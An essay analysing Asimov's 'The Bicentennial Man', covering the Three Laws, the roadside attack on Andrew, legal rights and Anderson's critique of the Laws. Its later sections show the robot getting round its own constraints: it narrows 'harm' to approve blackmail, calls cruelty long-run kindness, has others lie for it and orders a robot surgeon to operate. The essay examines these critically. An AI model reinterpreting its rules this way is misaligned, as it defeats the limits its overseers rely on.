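| Take yourself apart (planned) | Allows it, if his loss harms no human | Obey | Opposes it, but gives way | George arrives before they give the order |

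None of these orders seems to harm a human being, so Andrew has no ground for refusing them. He comes closest to refusing when the tall man tells him to stand on his head, and he starts to explain that the head is not meant for that. Clarke notes that the Laws would generally let a robot ask for an order to be clarified, but the tall man interrupts him. He says that it is an order and that Andrew should try even if he doesn't know how, so Andrew can't use inability as a reason not to try.

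Andrew cannot fight back for a different reason. He could not defend himself without "possibly hurting them", and that possibility is enough to rule it out. Clarke writes that a robot could successfully defend itself against people only if it were quick and dexterous enough to avoid using injurious force. Andrew, a heavy metal robot who has just fallen over, can hardly count on being that careful.

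Andrew could still have run away without hurting anyone, and the Third Law would have favoured this as soon as the men talked about taking him apart. But the tall man had already told him to lie there. That order sounds like the mildest they gave, but it did the most to make the rest of their plan possible.

It also keeps him from asking for help. Andrew sees George coming over a rise and would like to signal to him, but the last order was "Just lie there!" Most people would think they could obey this and still shout, but Andrew takes it more strictly. Clarke discusses a similar problem with robots under orders to wait. A person told to do nothing until called will still attend to bodily needs, while a robot may take the words literally and suspend most of its functions, so an attacker could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait. Andrew is less helpless, since he can answer when George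 speaks to him. But when George asks whether something has gone wrong, he replies, "I am well, George." He explains what the men intended only after George asks what they were doing.

The men never order Andrew to dismantle himself, although Anderson summarizes the story as if they did. One suggests it because "it would be fun to watch him try", and the other wants to get him off the road first. Clarke writes that a human could apparently order a robot to dismantle itself, "within the limits of paradox". The paradox is presumably that a robot taking itself apart would eventually lose the hands it needed to finish.

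On the plain wording of the Laws, Andrew would have had to obey. But Clarke also quotes a later novel in which robots on other worlds have a stronger Third Law and would question an order to destroy themselves unless there were a legitimate reason for it. Such robots would still be safe for people to live with, and two bored men could not destroy one for fun. The company could presumably have built Andrew this way, since it had strengthened Speedy's Third Law to protect an expensive machine.

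Andrew's own Laws might have given him a reason to refuse. Clarke notes that in various stories a robot need not obey an order to destroy itself if obeying would harm a human. Losing Andrew would surely have hurt Little Miss. If fear of hurting Sir could keep him silent for years, fear of hurting her might have been a reason not to take himself apart. This argument assumes that grief counts as harm, and Andrew doesn't think of it while he is on the ground.

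Andrew thinks instead about what would happen if he defended himself. "At that thought", he feels all his moving parts contract slightly, and he quivers. Anderson takes the quivering as a sign that Andrew can suffer, and links it to his realization that he cannot protect himself. But the sentence just before "At that thought" is about hurting the men and breaking the First Law. If that is the thought that makes him quiver, he is distressed at the idea of injuring two people who plan to dismantle him, which could still be suffering but would not be fear for himself.

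### A robot that nobody owns

The two men discuss whether they can get away with it. One argues that if Andrew doesn't belong to anyone, "it could be ours as much as someone else's". The tall man asks who would object and adds, "We're not damaging property."

In the first argument, Andrew is like a wild animal or a discarded object, which in many legal systems belongs to whoever takes it. The argument fails under the freedom ruling, because taking him as property would deny him his freedom.

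The second argument is harder to answer. The crucial sentence of the ruling is about freedom and doesn't deal with injury. Asimov mentions no law at this point in the story against harming an ownerless robot, and the law against harmful orders comes later. One could reply that the men are damaging Andrew's own property. He later tells the president of U.S. Robots that he owns himself, and if that is already true during the attack, his body belongs to him.

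But owning himself gives Andrew little protection, because he has to obey orders. Someone who wants to dismantle a neighbour's robot needs the neighbour's permission, which the neighbour can refuse, but someone who wants to dismantle Andrew can order him to give permission. Something like this happens when George asks what has been happening and the tall man answers, "We politely asked him to take his clothes off." They were not polite, but Andrew did take his clothes off himself, and an outsider could have mistaken that for consent.

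If the same men had met a robot that Sir owned and had sent on an errand, they could have given it the same orders, and it would have been just as unable to fight them. But it would already have been under an order from Sir and could have told them so, as Andrew told Miss. Sir could also have firmly ordered it beforehand to come straight home and let nobody damage it.

This would not have been reliable, because the Laws give an owner's order no special status and a stranger who spoke harshly enough might have overridden it. If the two orders had been equally strong, the robot might have frozen, which would have made it easy to take apart. According to Clarke, Asimov's later novels call this kind of freezing "roblock".

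Andrew would have been better protected as Sir's property. Whatever Andrew did, the men would have been destroying valuable property belonging to a member of the Regional Legislature, who could have sued them. The tall man obviously cares whether the robot has an owner. When George appears, both men step back and wait, and the tall man soon asks, "That your robot, Mac?" If George had said yes, they would probably have left.

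George answers, "He's no one's robot." This is true, and decent to say in front of Andrew, but it gives up any claim of ownership, the one claim the men might have respected. The tall man immediately asks what it has to do with George if he doesn't own Andrew.

Property law protects a robot much as it protects a car, for the owner's sake. The owner can scrap the robot or make it stand on its head. A stranger who humiliates the robot without damaging it may have cost the owner nothing. Andrew's emancipation meant that no owner could sell or scrap him, but it also left him without an owner to object when a stranger harmed him.

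The court's ruling left Sir, Andrew's former owner, still responsible for him. When Sir complained about this, Little Miss replied that it would be no great trouble because the Three Laws still held. Her answer makes sense if Sir was responsible for any harm Andrew might do, but it doesn't address harm that other people might do to Andrew. Sir is also dead by the time of the attack.

Andrew's clothes put him at greater risk. When George pointed out that no other robot wore any, Andrew replied that none of the others were free. On the road, the men can tell from his clothes that he has no owner. If he had worn none, they might have taken him for somebody's property, like the field robots he had passed, and left him alone.

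Anderson blames the attack on the Three Laws, which she says allowed the men to mistreat Andrew. She is partly right, since he would otherwise have walked away. But every other robot in the region has the same Laws, and George says there are almost as many robots there as people, so the Laws don't explain why the men pick Andrew. The men think they can mistreat him without consequences because nobody owns him.

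Anderson also has an argument against the Laws that does not depend on whether Andrew has moral standing. Immanuel Kant held that we have no duties to animals themselves but should still treat them kindly, because a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. Anderson thinks the same applies to robots that resemble us, and sees an example in the story when the tall man goes on to call George "pudgy".

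One insult is weak evidence for this. George had interrupted and challenged the men, and they might well have been rude to him even if they had never met Andrew. The argument is useful because it gives people a reason to leave a robot alone without proof that the robot can suffer. But it would protect Andrew only for somebody else's sake, as property law does.

### How George gets him away

George arrives out of breath and could not fight off the two men. He tells Andrew to stand up, which cancels their order to lie there, and neither man repeats it.

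When the tall man asks whether George is going to attack them, George says he doesn't have to. He says that Andrew values the Martins more than anyone else and will choose George over the two men when George tells him that they are threatening his life and plan to kill him. George says this in front of Andrew, so he can hardly expect to deceive him. He then tells Andrew that he is in danger and about to come to harm, and orders him to move toward the men. Andrew obeys, and the men run.

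"I couldn't have hurt them, George," Andrew says afterwards, because he could see that they were not attacking George. George replies that he never ordered an attack, only told Andrew to move toward them, and that they ran because they were afraid.

George falsely claimed to be in danger so that the First Law would seem to apply, but Andrew did not believe him. Andrew moved because the Second Law required him to obey George's order, and walking toward somebody does no harm. If either man had shouted "Stop!", Andrew would have had two conflicting orders and might have stopped or frozen. It is odd that neither man tried this, since they had been ordering him about only minutes earlier. Perhaps they believed George and thought no order could stop Andrew from saving a life.

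It is not clear what Andrew would have done if the men had attacked George. The First Law forbids him both to injure them and to stand by while they injure George. He says he couldn't hurt them because they weren't attacking, which suggests that he might have used force if they had been. Asimov's other stories differ on such cases. Clarke quotes one in which a robot tells a person it must guard his safety over someone else's, and another in which robots "go by numbers" to avoid judging what individuals are worth. Going by numbers would favour the two attackers over George.

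The two men's fear of Andrew seems fairly sensible, although George tells Andrew that the fear of robots is "a disease of mankind" and Anderson also calls it irrational. The men were not afraid when one of them asked how Andrew could stop them, and they were right not to be. They became uneasy only after George described a situation in which the First Law might really make a robot attack somebody.

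Andrew's legal freedom does not protect him. He escapes because George finds the note, arrives in time and gives him orders. Even after the men have gone, George tells Andrew to relax and pick up his clothes. He also asks why Andrew decided to go to the library, when George would have brought him any books he needed. Andrew begins, "I am a—" and George interrupts, "Free robot. Yes, yes."

When George tells his mother about the attack, he says that the men did no damage in the end, which is much the same test the tall man used when he said they were not damaging property. Little Miss answers that the men could have done damage, and tells George to get the courts and the legislature to do something about it.

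## What the law gave Andrew and what it left out

When Little Miss sends George to the courts, Andrew has been free for about forty years. He owns a house and earns his living. Yet two strangers have just nearly dismantled him, and Asimov mentions no law that they broke. The words "freedom" and "rights" are too broad to explain how Andrew can be free and apparently have no legal protection from being dismantled.

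### Four things people call a right

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided rights into four basic parts. The examples here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005):

- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on a beach may pick it up, because she has no duty to leave it there.
- A claim exists where somebody else has a duty to the person who holds it. An employee has a claim to her wages, so her employer has a duty to pay them.
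- A power is the ability to change someone's rights and duties. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman acquires a duty that he did not have before.
- An immunity is the absence of such a power in somebody else. The US Congress cannot give citizens a duty to kneel before a cross every day, so they have an immunity against it.

Owning something usually involves all four. The owner of a computer may use it, and other people have a duty not to. She can lend, sell or abandon it, and nobody else can do these things in her place.

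A power in Hohfeld's sense is purely legal. The captain's order gives the midshipman a duty, but the midshipman can still put down the mop and take his punishment. By contrast, a stranger who gives Andrew an order after the freedom ruling presumably gives him no legal duty, since Andrew neither belongs to him nor works for him. Andrew is legally free to refuse, but he obeys because he is unable to refuse.

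### The money and the house

Before the ruling, even Andrew's money depended on Sir's goodwill. When Feingold heard about the bank account, he asked how a robot had signed the papers, and Sir said that Andrew could sign his name. Feingold's trust was meant to put "a layer of insulation" between Andrew and a hostile world. A trustee holds property and must use it for someone else's benefit, and that person can normally sue if the trustee doesn't. But no court had yet recognized that Andrew could have rights, so it is unclear who could have sued for him if a trustee had spent his money.

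Andrew saw the weakness when he told Sir that the law would not have stopped Sir from keeping everything. In Hohfeld's terms, Andrew had no immunity against Sir changing his mind. Sir answered that the law wouldn't persuade him to do wrong. That was a good reason to trust Sir, but it would not have protected Andrew from a less scrupulous heir.

The freedom ruling ended Sir's powers as an owner, because owning Andrew would deny him his freedom. The judge's crucial sentence doesn't settle whether ordering Andrew about would also deny it. If it would, the two men on the road had already broken the law by giving him orders, and George could have relied on the ruling. Little Miss evidently thinks the ruling didn't cover orders, since she tells George to set up a test case, make the regional courts "declare for robot rights" and get the legislature to pass the necessary bills.

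If the court left Sir responsible for any damage Andrew caused, as a parent may be for a small child, it freed Andrew from an owner without treating him as a responsible adult. Asimov does not say who took over that responsibility after Sir died. When one of Andrew's attackers asks George what business it is of his, George doesn't say that he is now responsible for Andrew.

Andrew had given Sir his savings as the price of freedom, so he took commissions until he had paid for his house, and then the family signed "the structure" over to him. The wording may mean the land stayed with the Martins, but the house is the first thing the text clearly shows Andrew owning.

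As the owner of his house, Andrew has a claim that strangers stay out and a power to sell it or give it away. But a stranger could order him to sign it over, and he would have to obey. Courts can set aside a contract signed at gunpoint, and perhaps they would also set aside one that Andrew was ordered to sign, although nobody would have needed to threaten him. No one in the story tries this. Human intermediaries continue to handle much of Andrew's property. The trust still exists when Paul, the last of the human Martins, leaves it the money he controls, and Andrew later holds his patents through the law firm.

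### George's speech and the harmful-orders law

George takes up his mother's demand mainly to soothe her, but he becomes interested in the legal problem. He plans the strategy and leaves most of the work to junior partners and to Paul, who reports to his grandmother nearly every day. She discusses the case daily with Andrew, who puts off writing his book to read the legal arguments and occasionally makes a diffident suggestion. In one of these, he reasons that courts and legislatures won't work hard for robots as long as people fear them, and he asks whether somebody should do something about public opinion. As a result, George begins giving speeches while Paul stays in court.

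In a speech to a convention of news editors, George says the Second Law gives any human being "a fearsome power" over any robot. Anyone can order a robot to destroy itself "for any reason, or for no reason". George asks whether this is just. People wouldn't treat an animal that way, he argues, and even an object that has served them well has some claim on their consideration. A robot can also talk, reason and joke with them, so they should give it some of the benefits of friendship. He adds that if robots have three laws to protect people, people could have "a law or two" to protect robots.

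An editor could accept some of these arguments without accepting all of them. The comparison with a useful object works even if robots feel nothing, but the appeal to friendship requires them to have minds. The appeal to fairness is the oddest, because people usually owe a return for something that others chose to give, and robots never chose the Three Laws. But this arguably means people owe robots more, because a robot can't stop obeying when people fail to do their part.

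George asks for less than his opening might suggest. He accepts that people may give robots any order that harms no human being, and asks only that they give no order that harms a robot "unless human safety absolutely requires it". He never proposes that robots should be able to refuse an order. His rule is roughly the First Law with humans and robots switched, except that it would not be built into people's brains.

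Andrew's advice about public opinion proves correct, and the World Legislature eventually passes the harmful-orders law. In Asimov's very brief description, the law "set up conditions under which robot-harming orders were forbidden", was "endlessly qualified", and carried "totally inadequate" punishments. If the first phrase is exact, the legislature reversed George's proposal. He wanted to forbid harmful orders with an exception for human safety, whereas this law seems to allow them unless certain conditions hold, which Asimov does not list.

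Andrew later travels into town alone and tells Paul he expected no trouble because his rights are protected. This only makes Paul more anxious. He has already told Andrew that the law is "unenforceable, at least under most conditions".

Paul does not give his reasons in that scene, but some are easy to guess. An order given on an empty road leaves no trace. The main witness is the robot, and the offender can order it to keep quiet or to destroy itself. Paul later describes another difficulty to the president of U.S. Robots. Thoughtless people frequently humiliate Andrew for wearing clothes, he says, although the law forbids humiliating robots. Such vague offences are hard to prosecute when the people who decide on guilt don't generally disapprove of them. The president replies that his company understood this from the start. Asimov doesn't explain whether the ban on humiliation belongs to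 the harmful-orders law or to a separate one.

The law forbids people to give robots harmful orders without changing Andrew's brain. A man who breaks the law may face a light punishment, but Andrew still has to carry out the order. Clarke quotes Frude's remark that people can break the laws of a country, while Asimov's robots are "physically prevented" from breaking theirs.

Heavier penalties might have led robots to refuse orders to harm themselves, as well as deterring people from giving them. If ordering a robot to dismantle itself carried ten years in prison, a robot that obeyed would help bring that punishment on the person who gave the order, so the First Law might make it refuse. A trivial punishment would give the robot little reason to hesitate. Nobody in the story suggests using penalties this way, and it would work only if a positronic brain counted lawful punishment as harm.

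### A brain that owns a body

The robot-rights legislation is more useful to Andrew against a corporation than against strangers on the road. About a century after his manufacture, he asks U.S. Robots to replace his metal body with an android one that would look human. The company needs an owner's consent to replace a robot, and Andrew argues that he can give it because he owns himself. The president, Harley Smythe-Robertson, objects that if the company replaces Andrew, he will cease to exist, and no owner will remain to receive the new robot.

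Paul answers that his client's positronic brain is "Andrew the owner", and that the other parts of the robot are the brain's possessions. The company can therefore replace every part except the brain without replacing the owner.

This makes some sense of Andrew's remark that he owns himself. Ownership normally connects a person with some other thing, so it is puzzling how anything could own itself, but a brain owning an arm is less puzzling. It also follows that the brain is nobody's property, not even Andrew's, so Paul can use arguments about property to protect the body but needs a different argument for the brain.

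His claim against the company is weaker than he makes it sound. He says that U.S. Robots supplies replacements to anyone who "owns a robot for more than twenty-five years". But the company now leases its robots, so Andrew may be the only owner who fits the description. The company has also never marketed an android, because a survey showed that people would find androids too human. When Smythe-Robertson objects that making them is against public policy, Paul replies that there is no law against it. That shows only that the company is free to make an android, and Paul needs to show that it has a duty to make one for Andrew.

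No court ever rules on whether Andrew is entitled to a new body. Paul threatens the company with a lawsuit and bad publicity, Andrew reluctantly consents to the threats, and the company gives in and provides the body.

### Dismantling without a trial

At about a hundred and seventy-three, Andrew asks his lawyer, Simon DeLong, why he is not a human being. He has just spent five years on the Moon, where he led twenty human scientists and the robots treated him as a man. DeLong replies that this makes Andrew human de facto, or in practice. Andrew wants to be human de jure, or in law, which DeLong thinks would take an act of the World Legislature. Andrew goes to see Chee Li-hsing, who chairs the Legislature's Science and Technology Committee. She asks what rights he could possibly want that he does not already have.

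Andrew begins with the right to life, saying, "A robot can be dismantled at any time." When Li-hsing replies that a human being can be executed at any time, he points out that an execution requires due process of law. Dismantling him would require no trial, only "the word of a human being in authority." He then admits that what he really wants is to be a man. Li-hsing doesn't dispute his account of the law. She warns him that if the issue grows too heated, some people may decide that dismantling him is the easiest solution.

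This is startling, coming about 140 years after the freedom ruling. Destroying Andrew would seem to take away his freedom too, but officials evidently still have the power to do it, and he has no immunity from their decision. The judge wrote about freedom and did not mention life. The harmful-orders law doesn't protect Andrew either, because it covers orders that people give to robots, and an official could order a human technician to destroy him.

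Robots have more protection elsewhere in Asimov's fiction. In his last full-length novel, a character who wants to immediately dismantle a robot speaks of not waiting for "the slow majesty of the law". Clarke takes this as a hint that nobody could normally destroy a robot without going through the courts.

### A lawsuit that Andrew's lawyers meant to lose

Feingold and Martin begin with a lawsuit rather than the legislature. They argue that nobody has to repay a creditor who has a prosthetic heart, because a robotic organ takes away a person's humanity and constitutional rights. They intend to lose. At each stage they fight skilfully enough to force a broad ruling against themselves, then appeal, until the case reaches the World Court. This takes years and costs millions of dollars. After the final defeat, DeLong holds what is practically a victory party.

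This is a strange argument for Andrew's law firm to make. If people did not have to pay a creditor who had a single robotic organ, they would not have had to pay Andrew either, so his lawyers could have put his income at risk by winning.

DeLong thinks he and Andrew have gained two things. The court has established that a human body remains human no matter how many artificial parts it contains. The public now favours a broad definition of humanity, because everybody hopes for prosthetics if they ever need them to stay alive.

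The first gain is smaller than it looks because the court decided only that a human being cannot lose humanity by acquiring artificial parts. Andrew needs it to decide that a robot can gain humanity by acquiring humanlike parts, which doesn't follow from that ruling. A builder cannot make a new bridge Roman by using a few Roman stones, even though a Roman bridge may stay Roman through centuries of repairs. For Clarke, the novelette's key outcome is a defensible argument that giving people artificial parts leads inevitably to the humanization of robots. The World Court accepts the artificial parts but rejects the argument when it reaches the brain.

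The World Court treats an organic, cellular brain as the mark of a human being, and Andrew's is made of platinum and iridium. His lawyers helped produce this legal definition, which excludes him. The judge who freed Andrew had instead considered what his mind could understand and want. Andrew suggests to Li-hsing that the law might define a brain as anything capable of a certain level of thought. She says this won't work, because people who want to keep him out will insist on the difference between a brain that somebody made and one that developed.

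The legislature passes the act only after a final operation has made Andrew mortal. On the two-hundredth anniversary of his construction, the World President signs it and declares him a man. Asimov does not give the act's terms. Presumably nobody may now dismantle Andrew without a trial, though he is already dying. There is no sign that anyone has removed the Second Law from his brain. Li-hsing had once told him that the legislature could declare a stone statue to be a man. She meant that it was about as likely to do the same for him, but her example also shows the limits of such an act, since a statue with a man's legal rights would still be unable to walk.

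In the table, "implied" marks an inference from the story and "not stated" marks what Asimov leaves out.

| Stage | Who has an owner's powers over Andrew? | What may he own? | Are people at liberty to order him to harm himself? | Are they able to? | Has he an immunity from dismantling without trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and trust | Sir | Money in his name, which he thinks Sir could have kept | Implied yes for the family; not stated for strangers | Yes | Implied no |
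| Freedom ruling | Nobody, though Sir stays responsible for him | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Not stated at the time; implied no by what he later tells Li-hsing |
| Title to the house | Nobody | The house; not stated for the land | Not stated | Yes | Implied no |
| Harmful-orders law | Nobody | The house and his earnings | Not under certain conditions, which are not stated | Yes | Implied no |
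| Claim against U.S. Robots | Andrew himself, according to Paul; no court decides | His body, on Paul's argument | No change stated | Yes | Implied no |
| Prosthetic-heart suit | No change stated | Money and patents, through the trust and the firm | No change stated | Implied yes | No, on Andrew's account shortly before the suit |
| Act declaring him a man | Implied nobody | Implied the same as any human being | Not stated | Implied yes, since nobody alters the Second Law | Implied yes |

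A legislature could still protect future robots from harmful orders by making the manufacturer build them differently.

### Anderson's case against the Laws

Anderson thinks the Three Laws are the wrong principles to build into an intelligent machine, whether or not the machine has moral standing. A being has moral standing if it counts for its own sake when others decide how to act.

Anderson considers several tests that philosophers have proposed for moral standing. Jeremy Bentham asked whether a being can suffer, and Kant required self-consciousness. Tooley connected rights with the capacity for desire. Tibor Machan held that only beings who can behave morally have rights. Mary Anne Warren listed six characteristics, including reason, communication, self-awareness and emotion. Anderson doesn't accept all of these tests. Machan's would exclude young children, and she thinks he confuses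 having rights with having duties. She also doubts that emotion should carry much weight, because it often gets in the way of acting morally. But she concludes that Andrew passes most, if not all, of the tests, and that it is therefore immoral to make him follow laws that treat him as a slave.

She admits it would be very difficult to show that a real robot passes any of them. So she also argues from the opposite assumption, that robots have no moral standing, using Kant's argument about cruelty to animals. Kant's example is a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. When the dog is too old to serve, the master ought to keep it until it dies, because such kindness helps him fulfil his duties to people. Anderson adds that the argument gets stronger the more closely a machine resembles us. George's remark about objects that have given good service is rather similar, although he seems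 to think people owe the consideration to the object itself.

Anderson's argument depends partly on the factual claim that people who mistreat robots will go on to mistreat one another, and the attack on Andrew provides little evidence for it. Even if the claim is true, the argument is about how people should behave, not how robots should be made. Anderson notes that Kant's view lets us force animals to serve our ends as long as we don't mistreat them. Kant could therefore have accepted the Second Law together with a good statute against harmful orders, which is more or less what George asked for.

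Anderson needs to add that it is wrong to build a machine that people can mistreat so easily if she is to condemn the Laws themselves. Paul's warning gives her a reason, because if the courts can't enforce a ban on harmful orders, only the robot's design will protect it reliably. An engineer could let robots refuse an order that would harm them for no good purpose, and the stronger Third Law in Asimov's later novels comes close to this. Such a robot would still cook, clean and carry for anyone who asked, so Kant's argument supports changing the Second Law but doesn't show that robots should be free to disobey in general.

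### Whether Asimov rejected his own Laws

Anderson also argues that in this novelette Asimov rejected the Three Laws as a basis for machine ethics, the study of how intelligent machines should behave. Anderson and Anderson (2011) make the same claim in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, and say Asimov believed that a robot like Andrew should not have to be a slave to human beings.

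The attack is good evidence for her argument, since Asimov shows how the Second Law forces Andrew to obey his tormentors. George's speech is also good evidence, since it has a sympathetic character asking whether people's power over robots is just.

But no reformer in the story proposes getting rid of the Laws. Little Miss reassures her father that they still hold. George wants to add laws for people. Paul threatens U.S. Robots over Andrew's body, but never over how the company designs robot brains. Andrew asks for freedom, a new body and legal recognition as a human, but he doesn't ask anyone to release him or any other robot from obedience.

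The characters' silence doesn't prove that they approve of the Laws, let alone that Asimov did. Changing Andrew's brain might have destroyed him, which explains why nobody suggests it. That risk doesn't explain why nobody suggests a different design for new robots, but politics might. George was trying to win over people who already feared robots, and proposing robots that could disobey would hardly have helped.

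Asimov's other writing counts more heavily against Anderson. Clarke reports that in 1985 Asimov kept the original three Laws but put a new one above them, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or to let it come to harm through inaction. The Second Law gained another exception, for orders that would conflict with the new law, but still had none for orders that would harm the robot. According to the encyclopedia article *Three Laws of Robotics*, he also wrote an essay in which he found versions of the Laws in the design of almost all tools. Knives have handles, for example, because a tool must be safe to use.

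Anderson could reply that these are rules for tools, and that Andrew has become more than a tool. That would fairly defend the narrower claim that Asimov shows the Second Law is unjust to a robot like Andrew, but it would not show that Asimov had given up the Laws for robots in general. Anderson had talked to Asimov about the novelette, and she does not say that he told her he had rejected the Laws.

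## How Andrew learns to act within the Laws

Andrew never asks anyone to remove the Three Laws from his brain. He lies down on the road because a stranger tells him to, yet he later threatens a corporation, commands a team of scientists and arranges his own death. A Law's hold on him may have weakened, or he may have begun to interpret it differently, for instance by counting fewer things as harm. Or the Law may not apply, because nobody has given him an order or nobody stands to get hurt.

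### Disapproval, a lie and a full minute

Some years after the harmful-orders law, Andrew visits Paul at the law firm and disapproves of his heavy makeup, which is in fashion at the time. Asimov writes that disapproving of people no longer makes Andrew very uneasy, as long as he doesn't say so aloud. He can even put his disapproval in writing, which he is sure he couldn't always do.

No Law mentions disapproval. If Andrew's old unease about disapproving of people came from the First Law, because criticism hurts them, then he can comply by keeping his disapproval to himself. Writing it down is harder to explain this way, since he is finishing a book he expects people to read. The unease seems to have faded, and it may have come from his built-in program for behaviour towards people rather than from any of the Laws.

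Andrew asks Paul for help in meeting the president of U.S. Robots, who has been avoiding him. He suggests that Paul hint to the company that a meeting might head off another campaign for robot rights. When Paul asks whether that would be a lie, Andrew agrees that it would and says he can't tell one, which is why Paul must make the call. Paul replies that Andrew is "getting more human all the time."

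The Three Laws don't mention lying. In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot lies because the First Law makes it spare people's feelings. Something still stops Andrew from lying, but he applies that restriction only to what he says himself. He has learned that he can obey a restriction and have someone else do what it forbids.

At the meeting, Paul threatens the president, Smythe-Robertson, with a lawsuit and a public campaign, then asks Andrew whether he agrees to this. Andrew hesitates for a full minute, which is a long time for a positronic brain. The narrator of Asimov's story "Sally" remarks that such brains react much faster than human ones. Andrew knows he is being asked to approve of lying, blackmail and the humiliation of a human being. He tells himself twice that it is "not physical harm", and manages a faint "Yes."

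The wording of the First Law does not limit harm to physical harm, and Andrew had once kept silent for years for fear of hurting Sir. This is the clearest case in the story of Andrew reading a Law more narrowly. The Law can't have weakened much, or he wouldn't have needed the excuse or the minute. The narrower reading is reasonable, since a robot that counted every humiliation as an injury could never take anyone to court, but Andrew adopts it just when he needs it.

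### Fewer people give him orders

Andrew's android body changes how strangers treat him. Before he had it, two men planned to take him apart when he first tried to visit a library. He now teaches himself biology in public libraries, where he looks normal in clothes and the few people who know he is a robot leave him alone.

Andrew's brain need not have changed for strangers to stop ordering him around. People don't usually order a man in a library to undress or stand on his head, so for most of his second century the story hardly tests whether he could refuse. His protection depends on people mistaking him for a human and having good manners, and a stranger who knew he was a robot could presumably still command him.

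Alvin Magdescu, the director of research at U.S. Robots, does know. After Paul's death, Andrew brings him plans for a combustion chamber that would let him get his energy from food instead of an atomic cell. Magdescu admires the design but points out that nobody has tried such an operation. "I advise against it," he says. "Remain as you are."

Andrew replies impatiently that Magdescu has no choice. Devices like these would also work in human bodies, and Andrew controls the patents. If the company refuses to operate, he can go into business for himself and take its customers. If it agrees, it may lease the patents, but only once the operation has succeeded.

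Andrew feels "scarcely any First Law inhibition" about these terms. Asimov explains that Andrew was learning to reason that apparent cruelty might be kindness in the long run. The inhibition is weaker because Andrew now applies the Law differently, weighing a person's distress today against the good that may come of it later. He turns out to be right in this case. Magdescu is still alive at ninety-four, when he chairs the dinner in Andrew's honour, because prosthetic devices do the work of his liver and kidneys.

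This reasoning is riskier than the excuse Andrew used with Smythe-Robertson, that the harm was not physical. That excuse at least rules out hitting people, but this reasoning could let a robot that is sure enough about the future justify almost any cruelty as kindness in the long run.

### Whether he disobeyed Magdescu

Magdescu tells Andrew "Remain as you are", which is phrased as an order, and Andrew refuses. He had once obeyed when George said "You must call me George", although George was only being friendly. If Andrew still treated such phrasing as an order, Magdescu's words should have stopped him. His refusal is the best evidence in the story that the Second Law has lost some of its hold on him.

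However, Magdescu had just said that he was giving advice, and his next sentence most naturally reads as more advice. His words may still have had some force. In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", which Asimov placed just before *The Bicentennial Man* in *The Complete Robot*, the robot George Ten turns down his human supervisor's help with a problem, explaining that whatever the supervisor says "may have the partial force of an order" and could inhibit his thinking.

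If Andrew's brain works in the same way, Magdescu's advice pushed him slightly towards staying as he was, and something stronger must have pushed him towards the operation. It could have been Sir's last order, to do as he pleased, which nobody in the story cancels. Andrew had told Miss long before that a prior order from Sir must take precedence. Sir's order didn't help him against the two men who shouted at him on the road, but it might outweigh a scientist's advice. The Third Law, as most people would read it, is probably not the explanation, because the operation put his brain at risk. Asimov doesn't mention Sir's order in this scene, so it is only one way to make Andrew's refusal consistent with the Law.

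The same doubt arises when the legislator Chee Li-hsing warns Andrew that his campaign to be recognized as human could get him dismantled. She also phrases her advice as a command, "Mr. Martin, let your life be," and he tells her that he will fight on whatever the consequences. In the later part of the story, Andrew never refuses a plain, harsh order that he is able to carry out.

There is also some evidence that the Laws are still intact. Andrew says near the end of his life that his pathways have not perceptibly changed, and Magdescu agrees that the operation did his brain no harm. If the Laws are built into those pathways, they are presumably still there. Andrew may just have become better at telling advice from orders after a century of listening to people. The Second Law would then be as strong as ever, but he would count fewer remarks as orders.

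### Giving orders to people

On the Moon, Andrew directs twenty human scientists, who never question his instructions. Back on Earth, he asks his lawyer, DeLong, to arrange the meeting with Li-hsing. DeLong begins to say that a man in Andrew's position hardly needs an introduction, but Andrew interrupts him, "No. You arrange it." It does not occur to Andrew that he has given a human being an order. He adds that he wants the firm's full backing and is calling in its debts to him.

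No Law applies here, because none forbids a robot to tell people what to do. Andrew's manners have changed. A smile from George was once enough to hold him back, but after five years of being in charge, he is used to giving orders.

The scene with DeLong shows that Andrew has gained authority over other people, but it doesn't show that he can now disobey them. He could give orders and still have to obey other people's, and DeLong doesn't test this, because he gives Andrew no order in return.

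### The surgeon

In the last year or so of his life, Andrew decides to have an operation that will slowly drain the electrical potential from his brain and kill him. He goes to a robot surgeon because he cannot trust any human surgeon "either in ability or in intention". A human surgeon might refuse, warn Andrew's friends, or order him to go home. The robot has probably never heard of Andrew, and it takes him for a man and calls him "sir".

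The surgeon first says it doesn't understand who the patient for such an operation could be. When Andrew says he is the patient, the surgeon objects that it must not inflict damage, which the operation plainly would. Andrew replies that it must not damage a human being, "but I, too, am a robot." The First Law protects only human beings, so the objection fails. Andrew then firmly orders the surgeon to operate, and it obeys.

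It is odd that Andrew can get the surgeon to operate, because it has to treat him as a robot under the First Law and as a man under the Second. If the surgeon believes that he is a robot, it has no duty to obey him, since the Second Law covers only orders from human beings. If it thinks that he is a man, it must generally obey him, but the First Law requires it to refuse this operation.

Asimov explains that, with the First Law out of the way, so firm an order from someone who "looked so much like a man" activated the Second Law "sufficiently". This fits "Runaround", where a robot follows whichever Law acts on it more strongly. An order from a manlike robot may activate the Second Law only weakly, but that can be enough once the First Law no longer opposes the operation.

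Andrew doesn't lie to the surgeon. He says he is a robot, but he looks and sounds like a man, and he uses this to make the surgeon obey. As with the lie to U.S. Robots, he gets someone else to do what he can't easily do himself.

This time he does it to another robot. George had warned the news editors that people could use a robot's obedience to overcome its instinct for self-protection, and Andrew uses the surgeon's obedience in a similar way, to overcome its reluctance to do damage. His order is not as bad as those of the two men on the road, since it injures only Andrew himself. He seems troubled by his power over the surgeon, because he first asks whether it minds that he can make it stand up or sit down just by telling it to, and it says that it doesn't. But the surgeon had given a reason for refusing, and Andrew knew which Laws would make it operate anyway.

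### The Third Law and "the greater death"

When Andrew tells Li-hsing that he has arranged to die, she says he can't have, because it would violate the Third Law. He answers that he had to choose between the death of his body and the death of his "aspirations and desires". He says that letting his body live by accepting "the greater death" would have violated the Law.

The Third Law doesn't define a robot's existence. Paul had already argued that everything except Andrew's brain was replaceable. Andrew goes further and counts what he most wants as part of his existence. This is not absurd, since he has wanted to be a man through six generations of human beings.

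A weakness in this argument is that the operation destroys Andrew's brain as well as his body, and his aspirations can't outlive his brain. He is choosing to fulfil his greatest wish and then die rather than live for centuries without fulfilling it. That may be a good choice, but it is hard to describe as protecting his existence.

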